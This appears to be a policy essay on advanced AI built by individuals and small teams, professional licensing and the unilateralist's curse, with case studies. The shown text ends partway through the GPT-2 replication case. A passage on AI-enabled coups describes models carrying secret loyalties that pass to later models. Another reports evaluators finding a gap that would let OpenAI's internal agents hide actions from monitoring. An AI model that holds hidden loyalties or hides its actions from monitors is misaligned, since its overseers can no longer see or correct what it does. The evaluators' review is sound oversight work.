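# Advanced AI built by individuals and small groups, and the limits of professional accreditation as a check

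## What a small group can build, and who normally checks AI work

Large companies do most of the work in artificial intelligence (AI), but individuals and small teams also publish new training methods, release their own models and modify models released by others. Often nobody outside the team reviews this work before it goes online. Doctors and lawyers cannot work this freely because their professions have entry requirements and disciplinary bodies, and people who worry about unreviewed AI work sometimes ask whether AI should have something similar.

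A small group here means one person or a team of up to about twenty that decides for itself what to build and release. Its budget can be any size. Oversight means review by someone outside the group who can stop or change the work, or punish the group for it. A friend's comments on a draft don't count as oversight, and neither does a safety policy that the group wrote and only the group can enforce.

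### From method to agent

An AI model is typically a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Before anyone can train one, somebody has to devise a method, which specifies how to arrange the network and how to adjust the weights. The method may take up a few pages and some code, and a better one lets a developer reach the same ability with less compute (computing power, measured in arithmetic operations or chips). For example, *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (Kembery, 2024) cites a measurement showing that the number of operations needed to match AlexNet, a landmark image classifier, fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019.

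The next stage, pretraining, is usually the most expensive. The model learns to predict enormous quantities of text, images or sound. More than 100 independent experts contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February. According to the report, pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

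Fine-tuning then trains the model further, on a smaller set of chosen examples or by rewarding good answers, and usually costs far less. One variant, distillation, uses a strong model's outputs as training examples for another model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a reported cost of about $10,000 for fine-tuning DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model, in this way, excluding pretraining. Some researchers have succeeded with as few as 1,000 examples. But distillation needs a capable model to copy from, so by itself it spreads existing capabilities and doesn't advance the state of the art.

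After that, the developer releases the model or keeps it in-house. Some companies let customers use a model only through the company's own servers. Others publish the weights, creating an open-weight model that anyone can download, run and alter, and that the developer can't take back. Finally, somebody may turn a model into an AI agent by adding software that gives it a memory, a web browser and control of a computer, so that it can carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Agents can write code and run experiments, including experiments on AI.

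A small group can come in at any of these points, so it might contribute a new method, a model it trained itself, an altered version of someone else's model, or an agent that runs on someone else's model. These escape review to different degrees. If a large company adopts an outsider's method, its staff will presumably test the resulting model, even though nobody assessed the method before it spread. An altered open-weight model has no such later check. The original developer may have tested its own version carefully, but those tests are little guide to a version that a stranger has since retrained, possibly to remove the safeguards. According to the Indian Express article *What is Thinking Machines' first AI model 'Inkling'*, organisations that fine-tune the open-weight model from the start-up Thinking Machines Lab could be responsible for making sure their version is safe. For an agent,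 the check depends on where the underlying model runs. A company can close the account of someone who misuses a model on its servers, but nobody can do that to a person running downloaded weights at home.

Most models that small developers release are probably altered versions of existing ones. The best evidence comes from *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025), which uses the full download history of Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models, and classifies the most popular models by who posted them. Unaffiliated users accounted for 16.5% of downloads up to 2022 and 38.7% in 2025, while companies' share fell from 69.2% to 37.0%. These figures show whose files people download, which is different from whose ideas are new. The paper also describes a growing layer of developers who compress, convert or restyle models that somebody else pretrained.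 Three such organisations accounted for over 22% of downloads of recent models. Most of this activity is far from the frontier, and the median downloaded model in 2025 had about 406 million parameters (another word for weights), against an average of some 20 billion.

### Who the small groups are

The simplest case is an unaffiliated individual who works on a home computer or rented chips and answers to no employer for this work, even if they have a day job.

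An academic team of a professor and four students may produce very similar things to a volunteer team of a dozen strangers who met in an online forum, though a university supports the academics and the volunteers have no such institution. On Hugging Face, universities' share of downloads has stayed at around 9% for years, while the share going to what the site classes as community accounts, many of them probably volunteer teams, has risen from nothing to 9.6%.

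Former staff of the big laboratories have also founded start-ups, which The Decoder, in *Ex-Anthropic researchers launch AI startup Mirendil to tackle scientific research*, calls neo-labs. Mirendil shows that a small group can be very well funded. Its founders, Behnam Neyshabur and Harsh Mehta, left Anthropic in December 2025. By June 2026 they had no product but had raised $200 million at a valuation of $1 billion, The Next Web (2026) reported. In September, Inc. Russia reported that the company had a little over 20 staff and aimed to build models that improve themselves with minimal human involvement. Mirendil raised another $1 billion on 12 November, according to Chen in *Mirendil's $1 Billion Series A*.

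Mirendil barely fits the definition of a small group and may already have outgrown it. Thinking Machines Lab, with roughly 200 people, certainly has. Companies like Mirendil tend not to stay small, and investors with a billion dollars at stake will want a say in what it builds. Mirendil still belongs here because a team of that size, with that much money and inside knowledge, is the most likely of the three to do something at the frontier.

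### The checks that usually apply

Someone who does the same work inside a large company or a university may face several people who can say no. A manager can refuse time and compute, security and safety reviewers can hold back a release, and a funder can decline to pay. An ethics board can withhold permission, but universities set these boards up mainly to protect research participants, so a project that has none may never come before one. Journal or conference reviewers can reject the paper, but by then the author has often posted it and the code online. Regulators can impose fines or bans where a statute gives them the power, and courts can award damages or punish crimes.

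For small groups those checks look roughly like this:

| Check | Unaffiliated individual | Academic or volunteer team | Start-up of former laboratory staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager | None | A department head at a university, with limited say over topics; none for volunteers | The founders, who are part of the group |
| Security and safety review | None | Seldom | Whatever the founders set up |
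| Ethics board | None | At universities, mainly for studies on people | None, unless the founders create one |
| Funder | None | Grant-makers, mostly before work starts | Investors, who want a return |
| Journal or conference | Optional | Usual for academics, often after the work is online | Optional |
| Regulator | Where a law covers the work | Where a law covers the work | Where a law covers the work, which gets likelier as the company grows |
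| Court | After harm | After harm | After harm, usually against the company |

So the only checks an individual is certain to face are the courts and, if a law applies, a regulator. Many people around a start-up have power over its work, but hardly any are responsible for considering the public's interests.

Small groups are missing less than it may seem, because for most of the period in which they have worked without review, much of the review at large companies has been self-review. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* still describes risk management in the industry as largely voluntary. In September 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed an accord with President Trump under which internal and external auditors would assess safety. That accord is also voluntary, according to AP's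 *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). Pressure on the companies is rising somewhat. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House body, the SI Force, has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

An employer can also discourage careful work. *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019) argues that the institutions that employ developers will always constrain them, and the constraint may be a launch date as easily as a safety rule. Someone working alone has no employer to set a launch date or review the work.

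### Codes, certificates, degrees and licences

"Professional accreditation" here covers several arrangements that differ mainly in who can punish whom. *Outsider Oversight* (2022), a paper on AI auditing, uses "accreditation" more narrowly, for schemes that non-governmental bodies usually run, and calls public-sector schemes "licensing".

A code of ethics is a set of rules that a professional association writes for its members. The association can reprimand or expel a member who breaks them. These penalties don't apply to people who never joined, and they are mild even for members, because an expelled programmer can go on programming.

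Certification is a credential that shows competence. *Will I need a license or certification for my job?* (US Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2016) defines it as a credential that comes from a professional organisation or other non-governmental body and isn't legally required for the work. If the certifying body withdraws it, employers may lose interest in the holder, but that matters little to people without an employer.

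When a degree is accredited, an outside body checks the university course's curriculum and can withdraw its approval. Graduates keep their degrees, and the accreditor does not oversee how they later use them.

A licence is different because it is legal permission to practise, and working without one is an offence. NiFhaolain, Hines and Nallur (2023), who favour a licensed profession for AI, describe the system in *Statutory Professions in AI governance and their consequences for explainable AI*. Professionals must register with a regulatory body, which checks their qualifications at entry and often afterwards. Breaching the rules of conduct leads to disciplinary proceedings. The heaviest sanction, normally imposed after a hearing before a judge, is removal from the register, which ends the person's right to practise. Anyone the professional has harmed can also sue for negligence, and many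 professions must carry insurance to cover such claims. In Ireland, 69 of the 229 regulated professions in the European Commission's database must do so.

Some licences protect only a title. Every Canadian province and territory reserves the title "software engineer", for example, but control of the work itself varies among them. A rule that protects only the title can stop a person from calling herself a software engineer while leaving her free to train a model.

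Few people in computing hold a licence. In 2025, 6.4% of American workers in computer and mathematical occupations had one, compared with 71.3% of healthcare practitioners and technical staff and 59.8% of people in legal occupations, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Certification and licensing status of the employed by occupation, 2025 annual averages*. Another 6.9% of the computing group had only a certification. Licensing probably has even less reach than these figures suggest, because the survey counts licences whether or not the job requires them and leaves out people who build AI in their spare time.

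### Nobody needs a general licence to build AI

Anyone may write a training method, or train or publish a model, without a professional qualification. Some uses, such as medical devices, have their own rules, but there is no equivalent of the medical register for people who build AI. NiFhaolain and colleagues state that software developers can affect the health, safety and rights of people across society but are not regulated as individuals.

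The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order of 2 June 2026, set up a scheme under which developers can give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before wider release. Under Section 3(c), nothing in that part of the order authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance for developing or publishing new models. CBS News reported in August, in *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, that the framework was ready and still voluntary. In practice, the government may already be stricter about the most advanced models. The MONITOR Act, a bill now before Congress, would require government approval before the release of an advanced model, and Hashim and colleagues think it "in effect" formalises what the administration already does. Even under the bill, the model would need approval, but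 the people who made it would not have to show that they were fit to do so.

### Three claims

The case for worrying about small groups, and for doing something about them, runs through three claims that can fail independently.

The concern about unreviewed hobbyists depends partly on whether small groups can make significant advances. If every important advance costs hundreds of millions of dollars in compute, hobbyists are not much of a problem. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, takes the opposite view in its notes. They predict that determined intelligence services would notice a large project, but that work on alternative kinds of machine intelligence might need only a few researchers and commonly available hardware. This conjecture needs evidence from actual cases and from measurements of compute.

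Another claim is that accreditation does not reach these groups. This is nearly true by definition for voluntary schemes. A compulsory licence could reach them in principle, but only if the authorities could say who needs one, which has so far proved difficult. *The social dilemma in artificial intelligence development* (2021) argues for a unified profession with a binding code, but concedes that there will be no stable solution while people can be unsure whether they are AI developers.

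The remaining claim is that other checks could work, whether on chips and cloud services, on the sites that host models, on research, or through the courts. Kembery doubts that checks on compute will hold up well as capable models get smaller and cheaper to train. A rule strict enough to catch one person with a laptop also costs that person far more, relative to their means, than it costs a company with a legal department, and enough such rules could leave AI to a handful of large firms. Proposals in Washington differ on whether to cover small developers. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that Anthropic's draft federal bill builds on a framework that would cover only developers that build very large models and have either AI revenue above $500 million a year or an annual AI research budget above $1 billion. Almost every small group would therefore be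 exempt. Representative Pramila Jayapal would instead require AI companies worth less than $1 billion to get a charter from a new federal authority, though her framework does not yet define an AI company, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026).

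## Theory: why many independent developers pose a problem of their own

Suppose that a hundred small groups each work out how to strip the safeguards from a powerful open-weight model, and that publishing the method would do more harm than good. After thinking it over, ninety-nine of them don't publish. The last group is just as well-meaning but values the benefits to researchers more highly, so it publishes. Everyone now has the method, so the other groups' caution has achieved nothing.

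*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes the unilateralist's curse, which can arise whenever any one of several people can act alone in a way that affects everybody. One of its historical examples is Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier who imported a dozen or two rabbits to Australia in 1859 because he thought a few could do little harm. Many other people could have introduced rabbits but hadn't. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

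### How the chance of a mistake grows

In the model that Bostrom and colleagues use, N people consider the same initiative, whose true value to the world is V*. Nobody knows V*. Each person's estimate is V* + d, where d is a random error, and each goes ahead if the estimate is above zero. If V* is negative they should all refrain, and a person gets this wrong when d is larger than −V*. With F as the cumulative distribution of the errors, the chance of that is p = 1 − F(−V*). If the errors are independent, all N people refrain with probability (1 − p)^N, so the chance that at least one goes ahead is

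P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

If the true value is −1 and errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, each person has about a 16% chance of wrongly judging it to be positive. With four people, the chance that at least one acts is already about 50%.

The same thing happens with much more reliable people, though it takes more of them. If each group has a 1% chance of wrongly going ahead, the chance that at least one does is about 10% with ten groups and 63% with a hundred. To bring the chance for a hundred groups back down to about 10%, each group's error rate would have to fall to 0.1%. These rates are only illustrations, since nobody seems to have measured p for AI developers. The formula applies only to harmful releases. Most of what small groups publish is presumably harmless or useful, and when a release is good, it helps that many groups could make it, because a few overcautious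 ones can't prevent it.

Nobody in the model is selfish, and their errors aren't biased in either direction, so the average of everyone's estimates would be a decent guide. But the outcome depends on the highest estimate, which tends to be too high, and more so as the number of people grows. Economists call the same effect in auctions the winner's curse, because the winner is often the person who most overestimated the item's value.

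The 63% figure assumes that the groups' errors are independent, which they often won't be. AI developers read the same papers and use many of the same safety tests. If all hundred groups relied only on the same test, they would all be right or wrong together, and the chance of a mistaken release would be 1%, the same as for a single group. Most real cases should fall between these two figures. Groups also watch each other, which probably raises the risk, because they can see releases but usually not decisions to hold back. A group that sees a rival publish something similar may conclude that there is no point in withholding its own work.

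Error rates will also differ between groups. If ninety-nine groups each have a 0.1% chance of a mistake and one has a 50% chance, the chance of at least one mistake is about 55%, and nearly all of that risk comes from the one group. An accreditation scheme that made ninety out of a hundred groups perfectly safe would cut the risk from 63% to about 10% if the ten outside the scheme were typical. They probably wouldn't be, because people who refuse review are likely to be unusually confident in their own judgement.

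### Ways to lift the curse

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position should become less willing to act alone, by enough to cancel the bias.

Developers could start by pooling their evidence and reasoning. This is practical for a few laboratories that know each other, but hobbyists often don't know who else is working on the same thing. Sharing the information is also sometimes what causes the harm.

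A person can also correct for the curse without talking to anyone, by estimating what the initiative is worth on the assumption that everyone else has considered it and declined. In one version of the model, true values average zero, and both the values and the errors have a standard deviation of 1. A person deciding alone should then act on any estimate above zero, but the threshold rises to 0.54 for each of two people and to 1 for each of four. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues on similar grounds against the common belief that the curse affects all agents, however rational. Bostrom and colleagues accept that ideal reasoners could escape it, but they doubt that real people can do the calculation.

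The remaining option is deference, in which people keep their own opinions but leave the decision to a law, a vote or an agreed person. Even a rule that the tallest person decides would work in the model, because it takes the decision away from the most optimistic. Microbiologists chose a more sensible form of deference in 1974, when they paused recombinant DNA research until a conference could agree on guidelines. A licensing body for AI would be another institution to defer to. National institutions are not enough, though, because if every developer obeys only their own country's law, the most permissive country decides for the world. A vote among those able to build the technology would leave out anyone who never learned how because they thought it was a bad idea.

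The curse also applies when any one of several parties can block something good. If a project needs approval from ten independent reviewers, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly refusing a good project, together they would block about 40% of good projects. Adding reviewers to make AI research safer therefore also makes it more likely that good projects are blocked.

A more basic objection is that the historical record seems to favour people who act alone. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues this partly from Bostrom and colleagues' admission that it isn't at all clear their principle would have improved that record. They discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War. Most of his colleagues with access to the documents would presumably have voted against it. Bostrom and colleagues reply that successful mavericks may be more memorable than failed ones.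 They also suggest that past scholars may have deferred to authority so much that a bias towards acting alone did some good, and that this deference may have largely gone from modern science, where prizes go to whoever is first. This seems true of machine learning, but it doesn't show that the field now has too much independence.

### When one mistake is enough

The arithmetic gives the probability of a mistake but not its severity. Society can tolerate a hundred groups that occasionally release something mildly harmful. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom considers technologies for which one failure, or a modest number, would be catastrophic.

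In "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis", Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far they have been white (beneficial) or various shades of grey (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nuclear weapons need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. If a sheet of glass, a metal object and a battery had been enough, hundreds of people would plausibly each have destroyed a city.

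Bostrom hypothesises that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law, and the world has no dependable way to solve global coordination problems. People's motives also vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. He defines devastation as an outcome at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global GDP that lasts over a decade.

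He distinguishes four kinds of vulnerability. Small groups matter most in Type-1, where a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that a few malicious people could devastate civilisation. The easier it is to use, the less destructive each use has to be. Civilisation would probably survive if five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, but probably not if they could spend that year making a pathogen that kills billions. In Type-0, the technology carries a hidden risk and its developers go ahead in good faith. Type-2a and Type-2b come from incentives, such as the military advantage of striking first (Type-2a) or the everyday benefits that lead millions of people to burn fossil fuels (Type-2b). Large companies racing each other seem to fit Type-2a better than hobbyists do.

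Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but considers it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He thinks a general defence would require real-time surveillance of the whole world. For narrower threats, he suggests milder measures, such as licensing amateur biologists and limiting DNA synthesis to a few closely monitored providers. Suppliers can help enforce a biology licence by refusing to sell materials to unlicensed amateurs. This check would be weaker for AI, because someone who has already downloaded a model's weights needs much less from anyone else.

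Bergal (2020), in *AGI in a vulnerable world*, applies the idea to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly, AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work. She worries that very many people might become able to build unsafe AGI before anyone can build a safe version. She thinks this is particularly likely if safe AGI is considerably harder to build than unsafe AGI, if progress depends more on software than on compute, if individuals' access to compute grows quickly while unsafe AGI needs only a simple extension of existing techniques, and if organisations can't keep their software secret for long. Even if somebody built safe AGI first, it might not protect the world from unsafe systems that soon followed.

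Bergal assumed that large organisations made most of the progress at the frontier, and that smaller teams followed close behind using far fewer resources. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, supports the part about resources. It estimates that the compute needed to match an existing level of ability fell 16- to 60-fold a year between 2023 and 2025. But catching up with last year's models is only dangerous if those models were dangerous, or if the world hasn't used the time to prepare. Bergal was unsure whether her scenarios added much to existing worries about AI.

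### Could a small team get there first?

Bergal's small teams follow the large laboratories. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, argues in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) that a small team could overtake the laboratories.

Byrnes believes that large language models (LLMs), the type of AI behind today's leading systems, will never reach superintelligence, which would outdo people in essentially every field. He doesn't argue for this premise in the post. He expects superintelligence to come from a different kind of learning algorithm, with what he calls a "simple(ish) core of intelligence". His evidence is the human brain, whose cortex has about 100 million similar units and whose whole design has to fit into a fairly small genome. People invented farming, computers and rockets with this same design, unmodified. Byrnes concludes that a much more flexible learning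 algorithm must exist, and he thinks somebody will eventually find it.

Byrnes then guesses that training such a system to human level would take roughly one consumer gaming chip, or in practice perhaps ten H100s (Nvidia's data-centre chips). Once the approach did anything impressive, reaching superintelligence might take between zero and thirty person-years of research, and a team of twenty could do thirty in eighteen months. Tens of thousands of actors worldwide could train such a system, and Byrnes thinks that knowing what every giant data centre was running would help governments only marginally. It would be more useful to watch researchers who publish experiments on toy models, but he considers regulating them too unlikely to be worth discussing.

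Byrnes addresses why no one has found this algorithm already, given the money at stake. He answers that some problems go unsolved for a long time and still have elegant solutions, and he mentions the Riemann hypothesis, which was unsolved when he wrote. Its proof with AI in November 2026 doesn't undermine that point, but it fits poorly with his forecast that LLMs would remain research aids in the same category as search engines.

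The most detailed reply is a comment under Byrnes's post. The commenter expects people to build weaker versions of any new approach first, probably combined with LLMs, and to run them on very large clusters of chips. More than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming chip, somebody with a much bigger cluster would have a system that automates large parts of AI research. The commenter also argues that a simple core doesn't guarantee quick progress, since a 30-page guide could convey much of what makes modern LLMs work, but working it out took years of research.

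Some evidence suggests that progress in LLMs has needed scale. An earlier estimate was that better algorithms made AI training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested key innovations from that period in small experiments and could explain less than a tenfold gain. Other innovations they found in the literature added less than another tenfold, for a total of under a hundredfold. Most of the gains came from innovations that help more as compute increases, according to *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a summary by the same research group, MIT FutureTech. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* similarly concludes that DeepSeek-V3's most important innovations work best at scale. A team with ten chips might think of such a method but would benefit little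 from it.

People who doubt that a small team could get there first also argue that LLMs have improved through many small changes, which would favour a large staff. The MIT work gives this argument less support, because it suggests that growth in compute may explain much of what looks like incremental innovation. A small group as well funded as Mirendil could therefore still compete by renting chips, which it can presumably do on a large scale.

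Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* takes the same pattern as moderate evidence that limits on algorithmic progress won't work without limits on compute too. Byrnes would say none of this applies to his scenario. He returned to the subject in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), and in July 2026 he added a note to the original post attributing any long series of improvements to LLMs' particular reliance on data and compute, which a brain-like system wouldn't share.

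He may be right about that, in which case the history of LLMs can't settle the matter. But while the brain shows that efficient learning is possible, it gives little indication of how hard the algorithm is to find, and the figure of zero to thirty person-years is a guess. The commenter's account, in which early versions are clumsy and expensive, seems more likely. Byrnes's scenario still deserves some attention because neither a licence nor a compute threshold would be much use against it.

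### The danger inside large laboratories

If small groups are the problem, one response is to leave advanced AI to a few companies with proper staff and security. With five developers and the same 1% error rate, the chance of at least one mistake drops from 63% to about 5%. But the formula doesn't account for the enormous power those five would have.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that a handful of people could use advanced AI to seize control of a country, even an established democracy. It considers people at the top of large organisations, namely leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials. The argument concerns AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons development and cyber offence.

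Today even a dictator needs soldiers and civil servants, who can refuse orders. AI systems that replace them could be loyal to one person. A chief executive might have a company's AI systems build secret loyalties into the next generation of models, which would pass them on to later models and eventually to military systems. Or a few executives or officials could keep the strongest models for themselves and use them to plan and carry out a coup. Having many employees protects against some of this, but the protection weakens as AI takes over their work.

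Davidson and colleagues think the risk is considerably higher if there is only one frontier project, and advise governments to avoid centralising AI development unless other risks make it necessary. They want developers to share their most capable systems with several independent parties and let multiple outside groups test them. This is a good argument against rules that would leave one or two companies in charge, but a weaker one for leaving every hobbyist unregulated, because someone with a small model at home does little to check the power of a frontier laboratory. Rules are most likely to do damage when they keep out serious competitors and independent testers.

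Recent evidence also indicates that a large laboratory's internal controls can have gaps. Two AI safety non-profits, METR and Redwood Research, examined how OpenAI monitors the AI agents it uses internally. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* (2026) reported that they found several vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* (2026) reported that only about 75% to 94% of the internal agent traffic from OpenAI's stronger models was eligible for monitoring. OpenAI said that it had since fixed the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not checked the fixes.

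The findings show what agents could have done, not that any agent did it. OpenAI had a monitoring system to test, which few small groups would have. But its staff had left holes in the system that outsiders found in about three weeks, so size and money don't guarantee good oversight.

Those outsiders were two people, one from each organisation. Even a few independent researchers can be very useful critics, but this review depended on OpenAI's cooperation. The company received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary from which OpenAI could remove sensitive information. The evaluators could not independently disclose what it had removed. Researchers who study open-weight models don't need a company's permission and can publish everything they find. Requiring a licence for all work on capable models would take away some of that freedom, unless the rule exempted people who test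 models built by others.

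## Case reports: what individuals and small teams have done

No small team has yet overtaken the large laboratories in the way Byrnes imagines, but individuals and small teams have changed how the laboratories train their models, and some have released products that caused trouble for governments on several continents. Seven of these cases are publicly documented well enough to show who did the work, what resources they had, whether anyone reviewed it beforehand, and what happened afterwards.

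### A formula posted on Reddit

In early 2023, many hobbyists were experimenting with LLaMA, a family of language models from Meta. LLaMA could process only about 2,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) at once. This limit, called the context window, comes from the length of the passages used in pretraining, and a model given text beyond it soon produces nonsense.

The cause is how LLaMA encodes word order. It uses rotary position embedding (RoPE), which rotates pairs of numbers inside the model at different speeds, like the hands of a clock. For a token at position m, pair d turns through an angle of m × b^(−2d/|D|), where |D| is the total count of these numbers and b is 10,000. The first pairs turn fast and help the model distinguish neighbouring words. The last pairs turn so slowly that they don't complete a single rotation during training, so a longer text produces angles that are new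 to the model.

One way to help a model handle text longer than it was trained on is to divide every position by s, the factor by which the new text is longer, so that the positions stay within the range the model saw in training. A pseudonymous hobbyist, kaiokendev, and a team at Meta came up with this at about the same time. But the method slows all the rotations that encode position equally, which makes neighbouring words harder to distinguish, and the model needs some fine-tuning to adjust.

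Soon afterwards another pseudonymous user, bloc97, posted an alternative on Reddit, *NTK-Aware Scaled RoPE allows LLaMA models to have extended (8k+) context size*. It leaves the positions alone and changes b to b × s^(|D|/(|D|−2)). The fastest pair then turns as before, the slowest turns s times more slowly, and the rest fall in between. For a LLaMA model, where |D| is 128, quadrupling the context window means raising b from 10,000 to about 40,900, which takes three lines of code. bloc97 derived the formula during lunch and tried it on 40 long prompts. LLaMA handled them with little loss of accuracy and no fine-tuning. bloc97 didn't have the time or money to test the method with fine-tuning.

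The post gave no credentials, and nobody had reviewed it, but anyone with the model could try the formula that day. According to EleutherAI, a research group that began as an online volunteer collective, the formula did worse than the simpler method after fine-tuning, and a fix first appeared as a proposed code change on GitHub.

*YaRN* (Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues, 2023) turned these posts into a full method. It leaves the fast pairs alone, stretches the slow ones, blends the two treatments for those in between, and slightly adjusts how sharply the model focuses its attention. The method needed a tenth as much training text as earlier ones, and 600 steps of fine-tuning extended a Llama 2 model's context window to 128,000 tokens. The paper's contact addresses link Peng to bloc97 and Quesnelle to emozilla, who had posted a refinement on Reddit. By then both were affiliated with a group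 called Nous Research.

Two large companies had already used the Reddit methods, according to the inventors. Peng and colleagues list Meta's Code Llama and Alibaba's Qwen 7B. Meta had a different name for its version but made the same kind of change, setting b to a million. A major conference accepted the YaRN paper after the companies had adopted the idea, and its reviewers assessed whether the method worked. There was probably little else to review, since a longer context window is useful for almost everything and not especially for causing harm.

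### Muon

An optimiser is the rule that sets the size and direction of each change to a neural network's weights during training. For years the usual choice was Adam, which calculates the change for each weight separately. Muon, which Keller Jordan introduced in a blog post in December 2024, treats all the weights in a layer as one matrix.

Muon keeps a running average, M, of recent nudges to the network's weights. A few directions tend to dominate M, so the network learns slowly in all the others. M is a matrix that can be written as UΣVᵀ, where Σ holds the strength of each direction. Muon replaces M with an approximation of UVᵀ, which makes weak directions count about as much as strong ones. Calculating UVᵀ exactly would be slow, so Muon uses five rounds of matrix multiplication, which AI chips do very quickly.

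*Muon* (Jordan, Jin and colleagues, 2024) has seven authors and reports some very small experiments with a training method of the same name. The method cut the record for training an image classifier to 94% accuracy on a standard test from 3.3 seconds to 2.6 on a single A100, an older Nvidia chip. It also improved the speed record for matching the smallest version of GPT-2, a 2019 language model from OpenAI, by a factor of 1.35. No journal or conference had assessed the method. Its main test was a set of public speed contests, in which anyone can rerun the winning code or try to beat it. This is a demanding check, arguably a better one than peer review, but it only measures speed.

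Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, later adapted Muon for much larger runs, and Jordan went to work for OpenAI. The blogger chizkidd (2026) credits Moonshot with MuonClip, an improved version that stops some of the model's internal scores from growing out of control. According to NVIDIA, developers have used Muon to train some of the best open models, including GLM-5 and Kimi K2, which has about a trillion parameters.

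Muon is a partial counterexample to the argument that small groups can't contribute methods whose benefits appear at scale. Jordan's team found it with cheap experiments, but most of the benefit went to companies with very large clusters, and Moonshot had to do further work before it could use the method at that scale.

### Deepfakes

The word "deepfake" comes from the username of an anonymous Reddit poster who, in late 2017, began posting pornographic videos with the faces of famous actresses pasted onto the performers. The poster told Samantha Cole, who broke the story for the technology site Motherboard, that they were not a professional researcher, just a programmer interested in machine learning. They used free software, including Google's TensorFlow, and pictures from the web. The project probably cost little more than a home computer with a good graphics card.

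The method trains one network to compress pictures of two people's faces into short codes, and a separate network for each person to rebuild that person's face from a code. Because the same network encodes both faces, feeding the first person's code to the second person's network produces the second person's face with the first person's expression.

Nobody reviewed this work, and it's hard to imagine who would have. In January 2018 another Reddit user released a desktop program that let people without programming skills make deepfakes. Reddit closed the forum in February, when it had about 90,000 members, and several other sites banned the videos, but the software had already spread widely. The company Deeptrace counted 14,678 deepfake videos online in 2019, and 96% of them were pornographic.

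The original user seems never to have been penalized or even identified. The Take It Down Act, which the US Congress passed in 2025, made it a crime to publish such images without consent and required platforms to remove them. These provisions apply to publishers and platforms rather than to programmers who only write the tool, and interviews with deepfake developers suggest that many hold users responsible.

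### Clearview AI

Hoan Ton-That had dropped out of university in Australia and made several apps that had little success, including one that put Donald Trump's hair on people's photos. In 2016 he began work on face recognition with Richard Schwartz, a former aide to Rudy Giuliani. Kashmir Hill, who revealed the existence of their company, Clearview AI, in The New York Times in January 2020, reported that they hired a couple of engineers, one to write a program that collected pictures of people from across the internet and another to improve a recognition algorithm that came from academic papers. Ton-That had started from code that researchers had put online for anyone to use. Peter Thiel, the technology investor, invested $200,000 early on.

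The result, Clearview AI, let a police officer upload a photo of a stranger and find other pictures of that person, with links to where the pictures had appeared. By the time of Hill's article, it had more than three billion images, and over 600 law enforcement agencies had used it, though no ethics board or regulator had looked at it first.

Large companies could have built this tool years earlier. Google's chairman said in 2011 that the company had held back such a tool because people could use it in a very bad way. Someone less cautious built one once the parts were free. This is close to a textbook case of the unilateralist's curse if the tool does more harm than good, which many police officers would dispute.

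Unlike the deepfakes user, Clearview has faced many sanctions. Several websites demanded that it stop copying their pictures. Privacy regulators in Italy, Greece and France each fined it €20 million in 2022, and the Dutch regulator added €30.5 million in 2024. Clearview, which has no office in the European Union, disputed their authority over it. American courts had more effect. In 2022 the company settled a lawsuit under an Illinois biometric data law by agreeing not to sell database access to most private businesses anywhere in the United States, though it still sells to the police. A separate settlement in 2025 gave the people in its database a claim to 23% of the company, because it didn't have enough cash to pay them.

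### Two replications of GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2 but published only the smallest version, which had 124 million parameters. The company feared that people would use the largest, which had 1.5 billion, to mass-produce misleading text. It released larger versions in May and August and watched for misuse between releases.

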